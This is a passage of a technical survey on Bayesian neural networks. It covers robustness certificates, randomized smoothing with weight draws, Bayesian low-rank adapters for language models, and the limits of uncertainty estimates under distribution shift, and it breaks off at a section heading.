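| 2 layers of 256 units | 0.001 | 0.968 | 2,716 |
| 3 layers of 64 units | 0.0005 | 0.348 | 59,305 |
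| 3 layers of 256 units | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 21.9 million |

The newer method took 13 seconds on average, and the older one took 8. The newer method's bounds are far tighter, but they are still 69.5 apart, which makes them useless even when the inputs can change by at most 0.0005.

On handwritten digits, the method of Adams and colleagues took about 15 seconds per image, compared with about 800 for the older method. It certified changes of up to 0.013 per pixel for a network with one layer of 512 units, and up to 0.0018 for one with three layers of 256 units. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0018 is less than half the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 took only 1.8 seconds, but the certified change was at most 0.00011, about a thirty-fifth of a step. A change that small cannot occur in an ordinary image file, so this certificate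 offers no practical protection.

### Measuring the worst share of outcomes

An average can hide very bad outcomes. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore bounds the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes (here $\alpha$ is not an error level). At $\alpha=0.25$ this is the average of the worst quarter, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average.

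The score in their image tests is the highest probability of a wrong class minus the probability of the right class. It runs from −1 for a confident right answer to 1 for a confident mistake. For a classifier of clothing photographs with random pixel noise, the score averaged −0.19 over all outcomes, 0.44 over the worst half and 0.89 over the worst quarter. The network was therefore often confidently wrong, although its overall average seemed reasonably good. Each figure is accurate to within 0.1 at the stated confidence.

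The method obtains these figures by drawing inputs and weights at random and running the networks. For a digit classifier at 95% confidence, estimating the ordinary average to within 0.1 requires 2,520 outputs, and estimating the average over the worst quarter requires 38,844. Halving the permitted error makes the number about four times as large. Halving $\alpha$ has about the same effect, because a smaller tail contains fewer outcomes and each counts for more.

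The comparison with Adams and colleagues uses the ordinary average. It again gives the distance between the upper and lower bounds, along with the time in seconds.

| Task | Adams and colleagues | Time | Zhang and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine curve | 0.065 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Robot arm | 0.137 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Digits | 1.572 | 25.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Zhang and colleagues do not state the sizes of these networks. More importantly, the bounds of Adams and colleagues hold with certainty for every input in the region, whereas those of Zhang and colleagues hold with 95% or 99% confidence for the average over randomly chosen inputs. If the network fails on one input in a billion, random sampling will almost certainly miss that input, but an attacker may find it. Looking only at the worst quarter of random outcomes does not give the worst case either. Zhang and colleagues'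 method therefore suits accidental changes, such as sensor noise, better than deliberate attacks.

The method also uses fewer independent draws than it appears to. It runs every drawn network on every drawn input, so 50 networks and 50 inputs produce 2,500 outputs. All 50 outputs of one network share the same weights, but the theory assumes independent outputs. If the main uncertainty lies in the weights, 50 networks provide far less evidence than 2,500 would. Drawing new weights for every input would make the outputs independent.

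### Scale in 2026

Verifiers for deterministic networks provide a useful comparison. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a July 2026 contest in which 13 tools tried to prove or refute properties of given networks. Each set of problems could take at most six hours in total, for example 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. The problem sets include vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier whose standard form has about 138 million weights, nearly 300 times as many as the traffic-sign network of Wicker and colleagues. A network's inclusion does not mean that the tools can verify it for large regions.

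The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bound propagation on a graphics card with branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Wicker and colleagues considered a similar method for Bayesian networks but expected computing time to rise sharply, because the cases would also have to divide the space of weights.

The sampling approach of Cardelli and colleagues benefits from better deterministic verifiers, because each network it samples is deterministic. At 3.6 minutes each, 292 networks would take at most 17.5 hours on one machine, and several machines could share the work. If the verifier runs out of time on a network, the tester would have to count that network as unsafe to keep the certificate valid. The approach also certifies only probabilistic robustness.

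To certify the averaged prediction, a user could draw 30 sets of weights once, keep them, and treat the average of their outputs as a single large deterministic network, as with a fixed ensemble. A verifier could then certify this network's decisions over a region with no sampling error. The competition's new specification language can already describe properties that involve several networks and nonlinear operations. But the verifier would have to handle 30 times as many weights, and the certificate would not cover the rest of the posterior.

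## What Bayesian methods cost and what can replace them

A deterministic network takes one training run, one stored set of weights and one pass per prediction. Bayesian methods add to some or all of these. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most demanding, since a single draw can take tens of thousands of steps, each using the whole training set. An ensemble of ten networks multiplies training, memory and passes by ten. Mean-field variational inference trains once but stores two numbers for every weight. Monte Carlo dropout adds nothing to training or memory, only extra passes per prediction.

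Several of these methods need too much memory for a large language model. A model with 14 billion weights takes 28 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so ten copies take 280 gigabytes, several times what one graphics card holds. Researchers therefore keep most of the weights fixed and put a posterior on a small part of the model.

### Posteriors for language models

A Bayesian treatment takes the least computation when it covers only the last layer. The rest of the network runs once, and only the last layer reruns for each weight draw. If that layer turns 3,584 features into scores for four answers, 50 draws take about 717,000 multiplications, compared with roughly 7 billion to process one word with a model of 7 billion weights. The draws add almost no computation, but they leave out any uncertainty about what the earlier layers detect.

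Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, reaches further into the network. It leaves a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains a correction,

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a layer with 3,584 inputs and outputs and $r=8$, the correction has 57,344 trained numbers instead of 12.8 million. Bayesian versions give a distribution to these numbers alone. BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) learns a standard deviation for every entry of $A$, which adds 28,672 numbers in this layer.

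In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) reduce this further with ScalaBL. It places a vector $s$ of $r$ numbers between the two matrices, $W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$, and draws only $s$ at random. This adds 16 numbers per layer, or about 1,000 for a model with 7 billion weights, whereas BLoB adds millions. They applied it to a model with 32 billion weights, more than four times the size in earlier work. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) takes a similar approach, modelling uncertainty about the rank of the correction instead of its individual entries.

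None of this reduces the number of passes, because ScalaBL still averages the outputs of several weight draws. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods on models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights, with ten draws for each method that samples weights. The table combines its measurements with the parameter counts from the ScalaBL paper.

| Method | Training | Memory | Passes per prediction |
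|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | One run | One adapter | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | One run, plus one number fitted on held-out data | One adapter | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | One adapter | 10 |
| Ensemble | Ten runs | Ten adapters | 10 |
| BLoB | One run | About 40% more trained numbers | 10 |
| ScalaBL | One run | About 1,000 more trained numbers | 10 |
| Laplace approximation | One run, plus the curvature | By far the highest peak | 1, plus gradients |

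A typical training run took only 5 to 20 minutes, so the passes take more time in the long run. All the methods that use ten passes were much slower than ordinary LoRA, and none was significantly faster than the others.

The ten passes often brought little benefit. On a science quiz used in earlier papers, temperature scaling, which rescales the model's probabilities by a single fitted number, calibrated the model about as well as BLoB did. On commonsense questions, the Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates when there was little training data, but the estimates from all methods became more similar as the training set grew.

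Temperature scaling cannot replace weight draws for every purpose, because it corrects one probability and gives no spread across draws. Samplawski and colleagues also let each model choose which questions to have labelled next, ten at a time. In that test, most of the Bayesian methods gave correct answers higher probability than the single-pass methods did. But all the adapters share the same pretrained weights $W_0$, so if those weights produce an error that the fine-tuning data do not address, every draw is likely to repeat it.

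### Drawing noise and weights together

A certificate against tampering needs input noise, and a Bayesian network needs weight draws. Averaging 50 weight draws for each of 100,000 noisy copies takes 5 million passes. At the pace that Cohen and colleagues measured on ImageNet, that is about 92 minutes per image instead of 110 seconds. (With a posterior on the last layer only, the body of the network would still need just 100,000 passes.)

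The tester can avoid the multiplication by drawing one fresh set of weights for each noisy copy, which takes 100,000 passes in all. The theorem behind randomized smoothing allows this because, as *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) restates it, the base classifier may be any deterministic or random function. For a fixed noisy copy $z$, a random classifier returns class $c$ with some probability between 0 and 1, and the argument about overlapping clouds of noise works for such probabilities as well as for definite answers. The pairs of noise and weights are independent, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to the votes. It would not apply if the tester reused one set of weights for many copies, because those votes would be correlated.

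However, this method and the nested procedure certify different things. The earlier two-class example shows the difference if we now assume that, on nearly every noisy copy, 80% of the networks give the right class a probability of 0.55 and the other 20% give it 0.05. The radii here leave out sampling error.

| What the tester records for each noisy copy | Passes per copy | Result for the right class | Certified class and radius |
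|---|---|---|---|
| Top class of an average over 50 weight draws | 50 | About 2% of votes | Wrong, about 2σ |
| Top class of one weight draw | 1 | 80% of votes | Right, 0.84σ |
| Probability from one weight draw | 1 | Average of 0.45 | Wrong, 0.13σ |

All three certificates are valid, each for a different smoothed classifier, so the deployed system has to compute its answer in the way the tester did. The last row is the one to use for the posterior predictive mean. Because an average of averages can be taken in any order,

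$$E_{\varepsilon,w}\big[p(c\mid x+\varepsilon,w)\big]=E_{\varepsilon}\big[p(c\mid x+\varepsilon,\mathcal D)\big],$$

one weight draw per copy is enough to estimate the posterior predictive mean averaged over the noise. The radius is again $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}$ of this average, if it is above one half. The draws are now numbers between 0 and 1 instead of votes, so the tester needs a bound for such numbers, for example a betting one.

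With joint sampling, uncertainty about the weights can also shrink the certified radius. Suppose every network in the posterior classifies 95% of the noisy copies correctly. The radius is then 1.64σ. If a tenth of the networks instead classify only 5% correctly, the right class's joint vote share falls to 86% and the radius to 1.08σ. A certificate for one trained network would still have a radius of 1.64σ, unless that network was among the bad tenth.

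*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) uses this joint sampling for models that predict numbers, and names Bayesian neural networks as one case. It deals with outputs that fall into separate groups. For example, if a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two paths runs into the obstacle. The method groups a first batch of outputs, draws a box around each group, and then uses fresh pairs of noise and weights to bound the probability that an output lands in each box. These bounds give a guarantee for the smoothed output that holds for every input within a chosen radius.

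The experiments apply the method to a traffic model and a drone controller, neither of which is a Bayesian neural network. In one set of 100 simulated flights, the original controller crashed 36 times, a version that averages across the groups crashed 41 times, and the version using the method crashed 10 times. The guarantee covers the controller's output at a single step, so it does not bound the number of crashes.

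### Uncertainty from a single pass

Several kinds of network estimate their own uncertainty in one pass, or nearly so. A distance-aware network treats an input as doubtful if it is far from the training data. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that the last hidden layer computes for $x$. A Gaussian process layer on top of them gives a variance of the form

$$v(x)=\phi(x)^\top\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi(x),$$

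where the sum runs over the training examples. With $\lambda=1$ and features of length 1, a direction that 99 training examples share has a variance of 0.01, and a direction that no example has used has a variance of 1. This fails if the earlier layers give a strange image the same features as a familiar one, so training also limits how much those layers can shrink the distance between inputs.

An evidential network outputs the parameters $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. If $\alpha_0$ is their sum, class $k$ has the mean $m_k=\alpha_k/\alpha_0$ and the variance

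$$\frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{\alpha_0+1}.$$

When the mean is 0.5, a very large $\alpha_0$ corresponds to weight draws that all give 0.5. An $\alpha_0$ of about 0.23 gives a variance of 0.2025, the same as when half the draws give 0.05 and half give 0.95.

Learning $\alpha_0$ is difficult. The probability of a single label is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, which is 0.9 for both the parameters (9, 1) and (900, 100). One label per input therefore cannot determine the spread, just as a marginal prediction cannot distinguish a fair coin from an unknown one. The training objective has to supply the missing information in some other way. Dirichlet prior networks, an early design of this type, train on examples from outside the task, but *Accelerating Monte Carlo Bayesian Prediction via Approximating Predictive Uncertainty over the Simplex* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2019) points out that such examples are usually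 unavailable in practice.

An epinet runs the main network once, then runs only its small attached network for each random input $z$. It still produces draws, but with much less computation than separate networks.

Cui and colleagues draw many weight samples from an existing Bayesian network, the "teacher", and train a "student" to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches the teacher's predictions. One part of the student learns the distribution's mean and another learns its concentration, $\alpha_0$. On 10,000 handwritten digits, a teacher using Monte Carlo dropout took 210.6 seconds and the student took 0.443 seconds, about 475 times faster. The student matched the teacher's 97.9% accuracy with the best of three training objectives and reached about 96% with the other two. An older student that learned only the averaged probabilities reached 92.1% accuracy, while its teacher reached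 98.4%, and it detected unfamiliar characters no better than chance.

Distillation replaces the sampling error in each prediction with the student's own error, which has no known size for a given input and which further runs cannot reduce. A user can take more draws from the teacher and compute a confidence interval for the posterior predictive mean, but cannot compute one from the student's output.

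### Networks that predict the result of sampling

The same idea can replace the input-noise draws in a certificate. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran randomized smoothing with 100,000 draws on the CIFAR-10 training images, then trained a second, surrogate network to predict each class's share of the votes from the clean image. Certification then took 18 to 25 milliseconds per image instead of 11,462. Producing the training data took 180 to 190 hours, so by these figures the method saves time overall only after roughly 58,000 images.

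The resulting radius isn't a certificate in the usual sense. The method multiplies the predicted shares by 100,000 and enters the results into the Clopper–Pearson formula as if they were counts from real samples. The formula accounts for sampling error but not for the surrogate's prediction error. If the surrogate predicts that 99% of an image's copies agree when only 95% do, the formula returns a bound of 98.9% and a radius of 2.29σ, although the true share supports only 1.64σ. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates need a stronger mathematical basis.

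Such errors were common in their tests. At $\sigma=0.25$, their largest surrogate gave 18.7% of the images a larger radius than sampling did, by 0.116 on average. The sampled radii of these images averaged 0.54, and 100,000 draws underestimate a radius of that size by only about 0.01. Many of the surrogate's larger radii therefore exceed what the vote share can justify.

RRISE, the June 2026 method of Park and colleagues, adds a calibration step to deal with this. Its surrogate predicts the winning vote share $q_A$. On a set of calibration images, they sample to get a lower bound on the true share and record how far the prediction exceeds it. A high quantile of these excesses becomes a fixed offset $\delta$, and the radius for a new image is

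$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_A-\delta).$$

If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, $q_A-\delta$ is a valid lower bound with at least the chosen probability. This guarantee holds only on average over images, so an attacker can look for images on which RRISE's surrogate is overconfident. Ordinary smoothing keeps its error level for each image separately, including one that an attacker has picked.

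The guarantee also concerns the smoothed classifier, which RRISE no longer runs. When the radius is positive, the surrogate's prediction for $x$ matches the smoothed classifier's prediction throughout the ball, with the stated probability. But the guarantee does not rule out a change in the surrogate's own prediction if someone alters the image.

In the main comparison, Park and colleagues allow an error level of 25% and report certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of sampling with 10,000 draws. Their figures for stricter error levels cannot be correct. A certificate requires $q_A-\delta$ to exceed one half, so an offset $\delta$ above 0.5 rules out every certificate. For CIFAR-100 the offset is 0.57 at an error level of 5%, yet the reported certified accuracy is 33.9%, the same as at 25%.

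One can recompute the strictest level from their other results. When the offset is above 0.25, every certified image has a calibrated share between 0.5 and 0.75. Those results include how many images fall in that range and how many of those the surrogate classifies correctly.

| Dataset | Offset at 1% error | Certified accuracy, reported | Certified accuracy, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.28 | 87.4% | 84.8% |
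| CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 70.3% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 33.9% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.66 | 27.4% | 0% |

The reported numbers evidently do not include the offset, which also casts doubt on the close agreement at 25%. Tightening the error level weakens the sampling bound far less. With 10,000 draws, going from 25% to 1% lowers the bound on the vote share by less than 0.01. The evaluation also includes the calibration images, which make up a tenth of the test set.

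How much computation RRISE saves depends on how many images are certified. For CIFAR-10, generating the surrogate's training data takes 500 million passes, as many as certifying 50,000 images with 10,000 draws each. RRISE breaks even only after about 211,000 images against an adaptive procedure that averages 2,373 draws per image, and after about 181,000 against one that averages 2,758.

### Letting a learned score choose the budget

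Bhardwaj and colleagues noticed that their surrogate gives similar outputs for the same input and no information about how certain it is. They suggested that ideas from Bayesian neural networks could provide this information and help decide how many samples a certificate needs. They did not test this, but using learned predictions to choose the number of samples seems safer than using them to replace the samples.

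In this arrangement, a learned score chooses the number of draws $N$ for an input. The tester then takes $N$ fresh draws and computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound from them. For each possible budget $n$, the bound is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, so

$$P(\text{false certificate})=\sum_n P(N=n)\,P(\text{false certificate}\mid N=n)\le\alpha,$$

however poor the score is. The next table shows the effect of errors in the score when the tester wants a radius of one σ, which requires a vote share above 0.841, at $\alpha=0.001$.

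| Predicted share | Budget | True share | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.95 | Certified about 97% of the time |
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.85 | Nearly always abstains, though 40,000 draws would usually succeed |
| 0.85 | 40,000 | 0.95 | Certified, with most of the draws wasted |
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.80 | False certificate, with probability below 0.1% |

The inequality holds only if the tester excludes every draw that helped choose the budget. Chen and colleagues violate this condition by including their first 1,000 copies in the final bound. Figueiredo and colleagues meet it by drawing a new batch after the boxes are set. The tester must also fix the budget before the first fresh draw and keep to it. A second attempt after an abstention needs its own share of $\alpha$.

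The score may set the number of draws but not the noise level $\sigma$. The smoothing theorem assumes the same noise for an image and its altered versions, so choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image would require a different proof. If the certificate includes weight draws, choosing the posterior separately for each image would also require a different proof.

A surrogate's predicted vote share is probably a better guide to the number of draws needed than a Bayesian network's spread, because that number depends mainly on the vote share's distance from the threshold. A Bayesian surrogate could combine the two approaches by giving a range of plausible vote shares, and the tester could choose a budget large enough for the less favourable end. This would make abstentions that waste many draws rarer on images for which the surrogate has little relevant training data.

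Confidence sequences need no sample budget, but they can use the score to set bets. The betting method's guarantee holds for any bets the tester fixes before seeing the next draw, so the tester can start from the predicted vote share instead of one half. To protect against a bad prediction, the tester can split the initial wealth equally between two strategies, one based on the score and one based only on the draws. The combined wealth is always at least half of what the better strategy would have produced with all the initial wealth. For an image with a vote share of 0.95 and the same threshold of 0.841, making up that factor of two takes about 12 extra draws.

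## How far the uncertainty estimates can be trusted

When the certificate is computed from fresh draws, a bad uncertainty score can only waste computation or cause an abstention. It does more harm when someone relies on the spread itself, for example to decide whether a system should act on a prediction or pass it to a person. The spread then has to be large wherever the training data leave the prediction uncertain, and in practice it often isn't.

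### Four sources of error

Let $\hat p_T$ be the average prediction over $T$ weight draws, $p_q$ the average over infinitely many draws from the approximate posterior, $p_{\text{post}}$ the average over the exact posterior, and $p^*$ the true probability. The total error is

$$\hat p_T-p^*=(\hat p_T-p_q)+(p_q-p_{\text{post}})+(p_{\text{post}}-p^*).$$

If the four values are 0.62, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20, the terms are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30. More draws can remove the 0.02, but an error of 0.40 remains. The 0.30 may come from a wrong prior or model class, from data unlike the training set, or from having too little data, which would appear as spread in a good posterior.

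| Source of error | Example | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few draws | Ten draws agree by luck | More draws |
| Poor approximation of the posterior | All draws come from one of several peaks | A better approximation |
| Wrong prior or model class | No setting of the weights gives the right answer | A different prior or architecture |
| Data unlike the training set | Foggy photographs after training on clear ones | Training data from the new conditions |

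### Calibration on altered images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the standard early experiment on unfamiliar data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on photographs altered in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. Accuracy fell, as expected, and a well-calibrated network would have lost confidence at the same rate.

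The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A quarter of the altered test sets had an error at least as large as the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
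| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference on some layers | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling fits its single parameter to familiar images, so it works well on those and on mildly altered ones, but much less well on strongly altered ones. On advertising data, it made predictions under shift slightly worse than leaving them uncorrected. The ensembles performed best under shift. Their size does not explain this, because doubling the width of a single network did not improve its results on strongly altered images.

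Dropout and variational inference used 128 draws per image, but drawing more than about five brought only small gains. The remaining errors therefore have little to do with the number of draws.

Good calibration also does not guarantee good predictions. On the altered ImageNet pictures, dropout had a smaller calibration error than the ordinary network but predicted slightly worse overall. Its median Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.754, compared with 0.733 for the ordinary network (lower is better).

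Results from small tasks may not carry over to larger ones. Variational inference was the most robust method on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet, and it performed very poorly on the advertising data. This is a reason to be cautious about the certified Bayesian networks in the earlier sections, many of which classify digits.

### An accurate posterior can generalize badly

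Most of these methods approximate the posterior only roughly, so the approximation might be at fault. Izmailov and colleagues were able to test this with their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference, which ran on 512 of Google's TPU chips and took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes over the training data. That is about 300,000 training runs at 200 passes each, the number of passes Ovadia and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

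| Method | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, altered images | Same top class as the reference, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient version closest to the reference | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Simplest stochastic-gradient version | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
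| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

On normal images the reference beat the single network by about six percentage points and the ensemble by one. On altered images it did no better than the single network and was six points worse than the ensemble. Among the stochastic-gradient versions in the table, the one closer to the reference was less robust. A better approximation of the posterior can therefore make predictions worse on unfamiliar data.

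A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), explains why. In the usual training set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black (zero). The weights attached to them are multiplied by zero, so they never affect the fit. Their posterior therefore equals their prior, and each draw gives them new random values. Suppose a unit connects to 100 such pixels, the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, and an alteration raises each pixel to 0.5. The unit then receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of $0.1\times0.5\times\sqrt{100}=0.5$.

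Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which pushes unused weights to zero, so the corners don't affect the network's output. The same problem arises whenever the training inputs have any linear dependency, such as two pixels that are always equal. On the most strongly pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single network.

The Bayesian network's uncertainty is justified in one sense, since the training data don't show what a bright corner means. But the prior treats every unused pixel as potentially important, which few people would believe about digits. More draws only bring the estimate closer to an average that is itself poor. An ensemble avoids the damage because its members ignore the corners, but this also means they would probably not disagree about a corner pixel that did matter.

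Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data do not vary, and it made their networks more robust. But it is still unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging systematically improves reliability on shifted data, according to *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (October 2026), a study of automatic sleep scoring. The study also notes that most earlier evidence comes from standard benchmarks and images.

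### The dispute over cold posteriors

A related dispute concerns the width of the posterior. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reported that the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single ordinary network, but improved a good deal after artificial sharpening:

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal D)\propto\big[p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T},\qquad T<1.$$

Researchers call the result a cold posterior, and $T$ its temperature (unrelated to the temperature of a language model's sampler). For a Gaussian posterior, $T$ multiplies the variance, so $T=0.01$ makes every standard deviation ten times smaller. If good predictions require a cold posterior, the spread of the unsharpened posterior is hard to trust as a measure of uncertainty.

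Izmailov and colleagues blamed the cold posterior effect on data augmentation. When they turned augmentation off, the effect disappeared, and on film reviews $T=1$ gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried. Another explanation, from *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), is that the makers of benchmark datasets keep only clear examples. If three people must agree on a label before an image is included, the label counts as roughly three, so its likelihood should be $p^3$ instead of $p$. As *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) points out, this strengthens the likelihood but not the prior.

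*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, 2021) produced the cold posterior effect in separate experiments with artificial curation, augmentation and bad priors. Augmentation was enough to cause the effect but not necessary. A single cause therefore seems unlikely, and so does a simple fix. This fits the results of *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022), where augmentation slightly reduced the effect instead of causing it. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect occurs only when the Bayesian model underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data less closely than it should.

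Recent papers still disagree about how much of the cold posterior effect remains unexplained. *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026) attributes much of it to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and treats the claim that the posterior is flawed as a misconception. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) treats the effect as a reason to question both priors and inference methods. In *Priors Matter* (2025), colder posteriors performed better in agents that learn simple video games by trial and error. The paper also notes that cooling means deliberately underestimating uncertainty.

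A temperature chosen for accuracy also shrinks the reported epistemic uncertainty, so sampling stops sooner, as it does with a narrow Laplace approximation. A certifier should therefore ask what temperature the developer used and why.

### Vanishing disagreement in large models

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found less disagreement among the weight draws of larger networks, although one would expect more because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, while varying the network size and the number of training images. On CIFAR-10, epistemic uncertainty was low for large networks with little training data, where it should have been highest.

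They then used the uncertainty to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. Detection was worse than chance for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot of data, because the unfamiliar images had lower uncertainty. It worked well for large networks with a lot of data, which is the more common case in practice.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation that starts with ordinary ensembles. If we group many networks into ensembles of $M$ members and average the predictions within each group, the total disagreement among the networks, measured by mutual information, splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them. As $M$ grows, every group average approaches the same value, so the part between groups approaches zero. For example, if half the networks output 0.05 and half output 0.95, the variance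 is 0.2025 across single networks but only 0.0081 across averages of 25 networks.

The 0.0081 is the sampling error of a 25-member average. It correctly shows that such an average is fairly precise, but it no longer measures how much the networks disagree. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may work in a similar way, averaging the outputs of many internal parts. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. Its small spread would help determine how many draws are needed, but it would be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty.

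To test this, Kirsch divided one wide digit classifier into ten overlapping subnetworks, chosen to differ while still fitting the training data. They disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but Kirsch acknowledges that it isn't proof, because choosing subnetworks for their differences may itself create disagreement. In the same digit experiments, wider networks disagreed much less, but their disagreement separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better. A fixed disagreement cutoff from a small model may therefore fail on a larger one, even if disagreement still ranks inputs usefully.

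The most direct reply comes from November 2026. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compare disagreement with the error that a perfect predictor would avoid. If $\bar L$ is the average loss of the members, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of the ensemble and $E$ the loss that no model could avoid, then

$$\bar L-E=\underbrace{(\bar L-L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible as disagreement}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}}-E)}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

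The invisible part includes every mistake that the members share, such as those caused by the architecture's limited capacity. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. In one family of models that differ only in their random seeds, the visible part, which is the disagreement between members, is proportional to $N^{-0.162}$ and the invisible part to $N^{-0.240}$, where $N$ is the number of weights. Using ten times as many weights therefore reduces disagreement by 31% and invisible error by 42%. If disagreement was 20% of the avoidable error before, it would be 23% afterwards.

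Disagreement falls in large models partly because the models have learned more, but it could still fail to reveal most of the avoidable error. The estimated share also depends on $E$, which nobody can measure directly.

Shared training matters more for the methods in common use. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained copies that branch off from one partly trained model and then see the remaining data in different orders. Copies that branch later disagree less. The formula fitted to these results predicts that copies branching halfway through training disagree about 63% less than independent models would. Low-rank adapters trained on a late shared checkpoint disagreed two to four times less than full copies branched at the same point. The spread of Bayesian adapters therefore probably leaves out most of the disagreement there would be between separate pretraining runs.

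Graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules or road networks, disagree little even when trained separately. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), ensemble members barely disagreed on shifted data, even though their errors grew. Ensembling improved the log score on that data by less than 3%.

### Disagreement that depends on training settings

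*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that disagreement between networks can overstate or understate epistemic uncertainty. In one experiment, a hidden fact makes the answer either 90% likely to be "yes" or 90% likely to be "no". The best prediction without knowing that fact is a 50% chance of "yes", and the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. Eight small networks started with varied predictions, but training moved them all towards 50%, so the epistemic uncertainty measured from their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 bits after 30,000.

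Each network had learned the correct prediction for one outcome, so their agreement gave no sign that a hidden fact would settle the answer. The same problem arises in the example of the fair coin and the trick coin. A calibration test would not detect it, because "yes" does occur half the time, as predicted.

The opposite error occurs in a linear model with more weights than data points. Training leaves some combinations of weights at their random starting values, so the variance of the ensemble's predictions is proportional to $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of those values. Doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the variance even if the data stay the same. If $\tau$ is the weights' standard deviation under the correct prior, the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$.

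### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

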